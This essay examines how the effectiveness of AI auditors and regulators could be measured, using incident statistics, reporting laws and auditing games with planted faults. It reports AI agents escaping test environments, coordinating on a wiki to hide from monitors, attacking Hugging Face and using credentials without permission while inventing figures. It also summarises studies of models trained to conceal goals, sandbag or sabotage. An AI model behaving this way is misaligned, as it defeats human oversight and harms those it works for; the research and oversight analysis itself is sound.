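# Whether regulators and auditors of AI safety can be evaluated for effectiveness

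## Who checks AI developers and what "effective" means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on the dangers they test for and the safeguards they apply. Outside organisations check some of these claims, and the laws of 2026 apply to both the companies and the organisations that check them. Whether the checking works is a separate question, and one that researchers have long asked about environmental agencies, financial auditors and hospitals. Much of the vocabulary for answering it comes from those fields.

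### The parties

A developer is a company that trains an advanced AI model or substantially extends one. Its safety framework is its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them.

An evaluator is an outside party that tests models or safeguards, either from its own offices or by working inside the developer for a period as an embedded assessor. An auditor examines a developer's claims, controls or conduct against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A model test shows how one system behaves under the tester's conditions. An audit also examines the company, including whether safeguards run where the company says they do, how well it protects the model from theft, and who decides on a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to look at the whole organisation, partly because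 a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". METR, a non-profit evaluator, does both. It generates facts when it measures a model's dangerous capabilities, and it analyses evidence when it reviews a report that Anthropic has written about the risk of sabotage by its own models. Buck thinks the two need different skills and finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often treat them as one activity. A capability test fails when the tester misses something the model can do, while a review fails when the reviewer accepts a false statement or draws the wrong conclusion from true ones. The distinction also matters for measuring effectiveness, because a single score would hide the difference if an organisation were good at one and poor at the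 other.

The public bodies that check AI developers are regulators and government AI institutes. Regulators have legal powers over developers or auditors. The institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models without such powers.

Auditors may themselves answer to an audit oversight body, which licenses, inspects or disciplines them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this for the accountants who audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

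### From a check to harm avoided

Five links connect the decision to check a developer with any gain in safety: resources, procedures, findings, changed conduct and harm avoided. Other fields use shorter versions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD framework of inputs, outputs and outcomes, which starts from the observation that a policy can be adopted with hardly any funding. Health-care researchers use structure, process and outcome.

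A hypothetical example shows how the links connect. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that every copy of its model will have a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor's resources are two engineers, six weeks and access to the company's configuration records. The engineers interview staff, send test requests to the public product, and compare a sample of the records with the framework. The public product refuses every test request, so an evaluator who could test only that product would have reported no problem. But the records show that the copy the company's own researchers use has run without the filter since the spring, because the filter slowed their experiments. The auditor writes this up as a finding.

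The auditor has little control over what happens next. Management can switch on the filter, put off the decision until next quarter, or amend the framework so that the promise covers only customers, which would make the company compliant without changing how anyone uses the model. Even if the filter goes on, it reduces harm only if something would otherwise have gone wrong, such as misuse by a malicious employee or an intruder with an employee's password. Quite possibly nothing would have happened that year, in which case the auditor's good work prevented no harm.

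### Three questions in one word

"Effective" can refer to any of the last three links: whether the auditor finds what is there, whether the developer changes because of it, and whether harm falls. Writers on AI auditing move easily between these meanings. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, says the primary goal of auditing is "to identify and therefore reduce risks from AI". This skips the developer's response, as the essay in effect concedes later when it says that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety.

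So an audit can detect a fault and achieve nothing else, or even make matters worse. Apollo Research lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the risks of audits. In the example, a customer who reads that an auditor has examined the company might drop its own precautions, even though the filter is still off.

Detection and response have both gone well in some cases. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed. These tests show that developers changed their conduct on those particular problems, but not how many other problems the institutes missed or how much harm the fixes prevented.

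Deterrence also makes effectiveness harder to judge, because an auditor who finds nothing may still have reduced harm. A developer that expects an auditor in June may switch the filter on in May. Apollo Research suggests that the existence of auditors may raise safety slightly, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the prospect of outside review may lead developers to invest earlier in safeguards. Both claims are plausible, but neither work measures the effect.

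A little arithmetic shows why findings alone are such poor evidence. Let n₀ be the number of faults that a developer would have if nobody checked, and n₁ the number it has when it expects an audit. Let d be the auditor's detection rate, meaning the share of the faults present that the auditor finds, and r the share of those that the developer repairs. If every unrepaired fault does the same expected harm h, then

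harm avoided = (n₀ − n₁)h + n₁ · d · r · h

The left-hand term is deterrence, and the right-hand term is detection followed by repair. If n₀ = 10, n₁ = 4, and d = r = 0.5, the auditor finds two faults and the developer repairs one. Harm still falls by 70 percent, and six-sevenths of that reduction comes from faults that deterrence prevented, which no auditor ever saw.

An outsider who reads the audit report sees only the two findings. A careless auditor who catches two of the ten faults in a badly run company would report the same number, as would a perfect auditor in a company with only two faults. An outsider needs d, the share of faults the auditor catches, to distinguish these cases, and estimating it requires some independent knowledge of the faults present. Crediting the audit with deterrence also requires n₀, the number of faults there would have been without the audit, which nobody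 observes directly. The assumption that all faults are equally harmful is crude too, since in AI one fault might matter more than all the others together.

The same three questions apply to a regulator that inspects developers itself. An audit oversight body tries to change auditors' conduct, and it can affect developers' conduct only through that change.

### The case for judging by procedure

A procedural measure records whether someone took the prescribed steps, such as running the tests, interviewing the staff and completing the file. Anthropic, for example, has committed to an outside review that uses procedural measures. There are better arguments for such measures than their reputation suggests.

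One argument for judging auditors by process rather than results is fairness. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review the dispute over which of the two managers should hold employees accountable for. Defenders of process accountability say that people should answer for what they control, and that judging them by results beyond their control rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. An auditor may have done everything right even though a client suffers a disaster, or nothing at all even though a client has a quiet decade. A procedural measure checks whether the file is complete, so neither auditor can blame a bad score on chance.

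Most of the laboratory evidence that Patil and colleagues collect supports holding people accountable for how they reach a decision rather than for its results. People who expected to justify their decision process put less additional money into failing investments, gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly than people who expected to answer for results.

The practical arguments for measuring process come from health care. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a review of methods, gives several. Process measures reflect the care that patients received, so a hospital can act on them. Deaths within thirty days also depend on age and severity of illness, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove those influences. Some outcomes, such as the return of a cancer, take years to appear. *Comparative indicators for cancer network management in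 England* summarises work by Lilford and colleagues, who looked at studies across several specialties and found that the link between quality of care and outcomes was often weak or absent. They concluded that outside bodies should not judge hospitals on comparative outcome data.

An AI auditor is harder to evaluate than a hospital on most of these counts. Hospitals have many patients and a reliable record of who died. Krause and Lewis (2024) note that much of the work of government agencies is hard to observe and hard to connect to changes in outcomes, and that agencies lack the simple measures of profit or sales growth. Oversight of a handful of AI companies fits that description closely.

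### The case for judging by results

An outcome measure records the faults a check found, the conduct it changed or the harm it prevented. The main argument for using one is that people can follow procedures faithfully without achieving anything. Patil and colleagues report the common complaint that process accountability decays into ritual, with people sticking to accepted practice and using it to excuse poor results. They also give a reason to discount the experiments that favour process accountability. In most of them, participants did not know which procedures the evaluator regarded as good, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. In an organisation with well-known norms, people can simply conform. An auditor with a published checklist seems much closer to that situation than to the experimental one.

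Bennear and Dickinson write that evaluators of environmental regulation have judged agencies by how many inspections they carry out and how many fines they issue, a habit known as "bean counting". These activities have some relation to the state of the environment, but Bennear and Dickinson call it imperfect and often poorly understood. For example, an agency could double its inspections by choosing easier sites.

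Experimental evidence also supports this side. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a hybrid of the two, or none, and ran a tournament for ten months. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Contrary to most earlier laboratory work, the researchers reported long-term benefits from outcome accountability in particular. However, forecasting suits such a test unusually well because events show everyone who was right. An auditor who declares a developer's safeguards adequate may never learn whether that judgment was correct.

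The public wants results from oversight. *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* makes this point about patients, who seek care to get well and are less interested in the hospital's protocols. People who live with AI systems presumably feel the same about audit files.

In medicine, the usual advice is to measure both processes and outcomes. *Developing process measures in value-based healthcare*, a study of heart-valve disease, explains that a hospital that tracks only processes may improve the wrong things, while one that tracks only outcomes may not learn what caused a bad result. *Assisting allied health in performance evaluation* reports a more selective rule from Mant, which is to use outcome measures where the service has a major effect on the outcome and the data are reliable, and process measures where other influences dominate.

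Mant's rule applies fairly well to auditors if each link in the chain is considered separately. An auditor with adequate access has much influence over whether it finds the missing filter, less over whether management switches it on, and very little over whether an intruder turns up. This favours judging auditors by what they detect, if someone can establish what there was to detect. Changed conduct is a fairer test of the auditor and the regulator together, since the regulator can compel changes that the auditor can only recommend. Avoided harm tests the whole arrangement, including the developer.

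### A comparison of nine regimes

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI. Eight are American, including those for aircraft certification, company accounts, credit ratings and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The ninth is European and covers large online platforms. The paper ranks each industry by "criticality", which combines the uncertainty and severity of the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in industries with higher criticality. In aviation, for example, they take part at every stage, while for radio devices private auditors do most of the work and public bodies judge the auditors.

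The paper defines an effective audit as one that accurately assesses the relevant benefits and harms with the least cost and delay, which adds cost and delay to the question of detection. But the authors "do not measure audit effectiveness directly". They assume instead that governance works when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry. They consider independence, resources, competence and access, all of which are inputs to an audit. For brevity, they leave out what happens afterwards, such as enforcement. Two regimes with the same division of labour would therefore look alike in the comparison even if auditors in one of them missed most of the problems.

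The staffing figures have the same limitation. Stein and colleagues estimate roughly 29 public employees on auditing work per billion dollars of industry revenue in aviation, 67 in nuclear cybersecurity and 0.2 in credit ratings. They use such ratios to gauge how many people an AI auditing body might need, possibly hundreds in a large jurisdiction. But the ratios don't show whether agencies have enough staff to find the faults in an aircraft or a credit rating.

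Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because independence matters most there. Brundage and colleagues prefer a mostly private system under public oversight, because governments struggle to keep the necessary experts and because they would rather not concentrate power over AI in one institution. Both positions rest on auditors' qualities, such as independence and expertise. Neither paper compares the faults that public and private auditors find in the same company, which would help to decide between the two positions.

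## What incident counts can and cannot show

The most direct way to decide between public and private auditing would be to compare how many serious incidents, such as deaths or the theft of a dangerous model, occur under each. Public auditors would check some developers and private auditors the rest, and an observer would count the incidents in each group after a few years. Researchers can compare workplaces and hospitals in roughly this way because injuries and deaths there are frequent enough to count. The comparison would be much harder for the most advanced AI, because only a handful of companies develop it and such serious incidents are rare.

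### What a clean record proves

Suppose ten developers go three years without a serious incident. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how high the true rate could still be. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect they were worried about. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A developer-year is one developer operating for one year. Let n be the number of developer-years without an incident. If incidents occur independently at a steady yearly rate λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The upper 95% bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

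e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Ten developers over three years make 30 developer-years, so the bound is 3/30, or 0.1. The clean record is therefore still consistent with one serious incident per developer every ten years, or one a year across all ten developers. Lowering the bound to one incident per developer per century would take thirty clean years, and confidence above 95 percent would take longer. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small early trials, gives a version of the bound for other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the bound is about 4.6/n.

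The true rate may be far below the bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. So three years without an incident should not count against an overseer, but a mediocre overseer with some luck could have the same record as an excellent one.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no burglaries are reported, which is much better evidence that there were none if 99 percent of residents responded than if 10 percent did. If only 40 percent of serious AI incidents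 would ever become known, 30 developer-years without a known incident count as 12, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

### How long a comparison would take

Comparing two overseers is harder, because the observer has to estimate the difference between two rates. Suppose developers under one overseer have 0.2 serious incidents per developer-year, and a better overseer halves this to 0.1. A conventional study would aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (its power) and accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference if the overseers were equally good (its significance level).

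The usual approximation for the developer-years needed in each group is

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 7.84 × 30 ≈ 235

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The rates are added in the numerator because each group contributes its own variance, which for a random count of this kind equals the average. A variant that compares the square roots of the counts gives 229. The study therefore needs about 230 developer-years in each group, or about 46 years with five developers in each.

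Over 230 developer-years, the first group would be expected to have about 46 incidents and the second about 23. The gap of 23 is roughly 2.8 times its standard error of 8.3, the square root of the 69 total incidents. About 69 serious incidents would therefore have to happen before anyone could be reasonably confident of seeing the difference. After three years, the expected counts would be 3 and 1.5, and chance alone easily produces a gap of that size.

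A larger effect would be easier to detect, but detecting it would still take too long. If an overseer cut the incident rate by 80 percent, from 0.2 to 0.04, the same formula gives about 74 developer-years per group, or 15 years with five developers in each group. No AI company has kept the same models, staff and safeguards for nearly that long.

### When better oversight raises the count

These calculations treat every incident as known, but developers and outsiders report only some incidents, and a good overseer may change the share they report. The figures below are invented to illustrate this effect.

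| Situation | True incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Better oversight | 14 | 80% | about 11 |
| Staff afraid to report | 26 | 20% | about 5 |

In this example, better oversight cuts incidents by 30 percent but raises reports by 40 percent. A minister who judged overseers by the number of reports would dismiss the better one and prefer one under which staff kept quiet and developers became more dangerous. Reports rise while incidents fall whenever the share of incidents reported grows by a larger factor than incidents shrink. Here the share doubles, while incidents shrink by a factor of about 1.4.

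*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives four possible explanations for a doubling of reported AI harms: systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. The count alone is equally consistent with all four.

Disclosure can strongly affect incident counts. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke out of test environments. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the companies often disclosed this weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. A plot of incidents by disclosure date would show a quiet spring and an alarming autumn, even though some of the incidents disclosed in autumn happened in spring.

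Differences in scrutiny also distort comparisons between companies. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he cited 80 known incidents. A company spokesperson replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the state's allegations. Even if the count is accurate, a company under investigation will have more known incidents than one nobody has examined, so the number doesn't show that OpenAI's rivals were safer.

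A new model can also change the share of incidents detected. Researchers catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found this reasoning much less revealing in its new model, Astra, than before. If detected incidents fell after such a release, the developer might be catching a smaller share of them.

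### Other explanations for a difference

A sensible regulator inspects the riskiest developers first, which makes inspection look harmful when inspected developers are compared with the rest. Suppose a regulator inspects five developers that average 0.4 incidents a year each and inspection lowers that rate to 0.3, while the five it doesn't inspect average 0.1. The inspected developers still have three times as many incidents as the others, even though inspection cut their incidents by a quarter.

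Comparing the same developers before and after inspection avoids that problem, but regulators tend to arrive after a bad year. A bad year is partly bad luck, so the next one would probably have fewer incidents even without them. Several things also tend to change at once after a scandal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of November, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published an outside report and agreed to let in more evaluators, and California had sued it. If OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027, a simple count could not show how much each of these changes contributed.

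AI models change faster than most things inspectors examine. A lift inspector can compare this year's accidents with last year's because the lifts are much the same. An AI developer may have replaced its models within that year and given the new ones more tools. An overseer who kept the incident rate flat over such a year might have achieved a great deal. A falling rate might only mean the developer had stopped running its most dangerous tests.

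Developers also choose who checks them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. If cautious developers prefer strict auditors, those auditors' clients will have fewer incidents even if the audits do nothing. A company in trouble may also hire the strictest auditor it can find to repair its reputation, which can bias the comparison the other way. Statisticians can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a company's size, but caution is hard to measure. Assigning auditors to developers at random would largely remove this bias, but there would still be too few incidents.

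### Better things to count

Better records would reduce some of these problems. Mandatory reporting would narrow the gap between the incidents that occur and those outsiders learn about, at least if someone also checked developers' logs for unreported incidents. California's 2025 expert report on AI policy proposed mandatory reporting by developers, modeled on health care and transport, as Mondaq's *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance* explains.

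A count also needs a denominator, which is the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. Santoro points to autonomous vehicles as the one area of AI that mostly has a denominator, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. The choice is more awkward in health care, where a hospital could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient encounter in which a system was running. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms. For AI developers, a natural denominator is the number of hours that agents spend working with access to tools or the internet. Without a denominator, a company that runs few agents would look safer than a careful company that runs many.

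The severity of incidents matters as much as their number. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a model found access keys online, used them without permission, and then invented the earnings figures it couldn't retrieve. This incident should be recorded, but a total that counts it the same as an attack on another company is of little use. Regulators could grade each event by the harm it caused and, separately, by the harm it could plausibly have caused.

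The second grade would add near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but didn't. They would help because they are more common. Suppose near misses are a hundred times as common as serious incidents, so that better oversight cuts them from 20 to 10 per developer-year. The formula used earlier then gives about 2.4 developer-years per group, or under six months with five developers in each. That is optimistic, because near misses cluster. One badly configured test can produce dozens in a weekend. If they typically came in batches of ten with a shared cause, the study would need ten times as long, or nearly five years, still much less than 46.

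But near misses may not predict catastrophes. The rate of catastrophes is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe, and oversight could reduce the first while the second rises. Suppose near misses fall from 20 to 10 per developer-year while the chance that each one ends in catastrophe rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. The rate of catastrophes would double, from 0.02 to 0.04 per developer-year. More capable models could cause this kind of change. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the next incident would be different because the AI would be smarter.

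One case, however, suggests that recording near misses can be useful. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. Nolan describes a report by independent researchers who found more than 15,000 edits in which agents swapped tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. In July a different group of agents coordinated over a file-sharing service before attacking Hugging Face. An overseer who had recorded the first episode as a near miss would have had a fairly specific warning of the second.

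One case picked out afterwards is weak evidence because nobody knows how many similar episodes led to nothing. A proper test would grade near misses as they occurred, then check whether the developers with more of them went on to have more serious incidents. But this test also needs serious incidents, which was the original difficulty. Researchers could start with breaches of intermediate severity, which seem to be common enough, and ask whether small escapes predict large ones.

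How well near misses measure an overseer's effectiveness depends largely on whether they have the same causes as serious incidents. An AI agent that escapes a test environment and does nothing harmful has defeated the same barriers as one that goes on to attack a hospital, so near misses seem a reasonable measure of how well an overseer improves containment. They seem a poor measure of how well it prevents deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who gets useful help from a model over several ordinary-looking conversations may leave no trail of smaller failures.

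### The records that exist in late 2026

California has the most developed reporting law in the United States. SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
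- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain types. These include an autonomous cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control.

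CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. That description omits the fourth kind, which requires no injury and so covers some near misses. The agents on the German wiki might conceivably have qualified, since they shared advice on evading monitors, but only if their conduct showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover these events.

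A developer must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, which is useful because outsiders often found them first in 2026. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must produce an annual summary with anonymised and aggregated information, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the first. A total without names cannot show whether one auditor's clients did better than another's. State officials could make that comparison from the underlying reports, but they would have very few incidents to work with.

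The European Union's rules allow 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the most severe. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki episode but would not say when the report arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

OpenAI also has a voluntary scheme, which it announced on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times as six business days for straightforward cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable, so the most serious incidents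 could be the slowest to appear. OpenAI cautioned against treating its first six reports as a guide to how often misbehaviour occurs.

Public databases are larger and harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. A separate OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the two evidently count different things. A third collection, ai-incidents.eu, merges seven sources into 25,824 records, but Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* notes that several records can describe the same event.

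Most recorded incidents have little to do with the overseers of advanced AI developers. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* used an earlier total of 346 incidents for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfake impersonation. ChatGPT was named in 35. Most entries identified no particular system, and nobody can credit or blame an auditor for an incident whose developer is unknown.

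The Loss of Control Observatory, which has funding from the UK AI Security Institute, collects posts on the social network X in which users describe AI systems that deceived them or ignored their instructions. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports more than 1,600 cases in 2026, including over 300 in July, nearly twice the June figure. The Hugging Face attack also became news in July, so some of the increase may have come from users who had started to look for such behaviour or thought it worth posting about.

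California may soon collect more incident reports. In November, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents developers must report, according to CalMatters. Later that month, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation to expand the state's AI safety protections and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

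The wider scope matters more than the shorter deadline for measuring overseers. Faster reports help officials respond to an emergency, but they don't change a yearly count if developers would have reported the same incidents anyway. A wider definition would bring in more near misses, but it would also raise the number of reports at about the time that new auditors start work. The state would need to keep a separate count under the old definition to avoid blaming them for the rise. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers itself. If officials did this at random, they could begin to compare auditors fairly.

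## Testing auditors against known faults and second opinions

Even perfect incident records would not show an auditor's detection rate, because they leave out the faults that never caused an incident. Measuring that rate requires a known set of faults, and the simplest way to get one is to plant it. An oversight body could ask a developer to set up 20 isolated test systems with faults like the missing filter in the earlier example, without telling the auditor, and then count how many of the faults appear in the audit report. This would take weeks, whereas comparing incident counts might take decades.

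A second auditor can also repeat the first one's work. This doesn't require planting faults, but the results are harder to interpret because both auditors may miss the same fault.

### Detection rates and false alarms

If the auditor finds 18 of the 20 planted faults, the measured detection rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 68 to 99 percent. The auditor could be missing anywhere from about 1 percent to almost a third of such faults.

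Ranking good auditors takes a much larger test. Suppose one auditor finds 90 percent of faults and another 80 percent. With the same power and significance level as in the incident calculations, the number of planted faults needed for each auditor is about

n = 7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

If the weaker auditor found only 50 percent of the faults, 17 faults each would be enough to tell the two apart. A small test can therefore identify a poor auditor, but it can't show which of two good ones is better.

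An auditor who reported a fault in every system would have a detection rate of 100 percent. A fair test also includes clean cases and measures the false-alarm rate, the share of clean cases in which the auditor reports a fault. When real faults are rare, even a fairly low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct reports. If 2 percent of 1,000 safeguards are faulty, an auditor with 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms would, on average, detect 18 of the 20 faulty safeguards and wrongly report faults in 98 of the 980 clean ones.

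| | Faulty | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor raises an alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Auditor passes the safeguard | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16 percent, are right. The passes are more useful, since the chance that a safeguard is faulty falls from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent once the auditor has passed it. In general, if p is the share of cases with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

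share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 30 percent of the safeguards were faulty, 79 percent of the same auditor's alarms would be right. If 60 percent were faulty, 93 percent would be right. Tests therefore tend to overstate how often an auditor's alarms are right, since organisers usually save time by planting faults in a large share of the cases.

A developer that had to investigate 98 false alarms to find 18 faults might reasonably start to ignore its auditor. If an equally accurate auditor gave a second opinion on the 116 alarms and made errors independently of the first, it would confirm about 16 of the real faults and 10 of the false alarms, so 62 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real faults. It would also wrongly dismiss about two real faults that the first auditor caught.

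The false-alarm rate is as hard to estimate precisely as the detection rate. By the rule of three, an auditor with no false alarms in 20 clean cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 15 percent, which is higher than the rate in the table.

### Auditing games

AI researchers have mostly used planted faults in auditing games, where one team trains a model to have a hidden problem and another tries to find it without knowing how it was trained. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its behaviour was scored and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the goal. This shows that skilled people can uncover a concealed goal, but with four teams the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 19 to 99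 percent, and all four examined the same model.

Adding more teams is difficult. Human auditors can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics as nearly impossible. The company therefore tested AI auditing agents, which can start each attempt afresh, and reported the results in July 2025. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts at the game the human teams had played, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

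Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person then had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. A reader commenting on the work noticed that the behaviours the agents missed included deliberately poor research and faked solutions to coding tests, which seem more dangerous than some of the behaviours they found. A detection rate that counts every fault equally would not show this difference in danger.

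None of these figures includes a false-alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, was designed to measure both missed sandbagging and false alarms. A model is sandbagging if it hides what it can do, for example by answering badly in a test for dangerous capabilities. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. The sandbagging models performed poorly unless the prompt contained a password. To make sure the ability was there, the organisers required the password to raise the score on at least one task by at least ten percentage points. The team also gave the honest models odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, that might make them look suspicious.

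The auditing team had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to settle whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that detection rates can't be estimated from one auditing team and ten models, five of which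 came from an easier practice game.

A game at Anthropic went better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that the company runs on its own models before release. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company at more than 97 percent.

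On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, which is why the title calls them "overt", while the British team designed its models to defeat the auditors. This explains much of the difference between the two results. The numbers are small here too. Three detections out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29 percent, and two clean cases without a false alarm provide almost no information about the false-alarm rate. The test also covered a developer's audit of itself, so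 it is weak evidence of what an outside auditor with less access would find.

### Which tools and access helped

*AuditBench* is a larger test, built to compare auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some copies by training on conversations that displayed it, and in others by training on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. This training made the test much harder. According to the team's summary of the work, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour in response to about half of the test prompts before it, and about 2 percent after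 the stronger method.

An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the most successful tool. That tool uses a helper model to write many varied text fragments, which the audited model then continues as plain text rather than in chat format. Two related tools also exceeded 50 percent. One makes the audited model write the user's next message, and the other forces it to begin its answer with chosen words.

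One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. In ordinary chat, the investigator rarely discovered this because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training conversations had included such people. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

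The improvement came from the helper model. When the investigator had to use the same three techniques without the helper, it did no better than with chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

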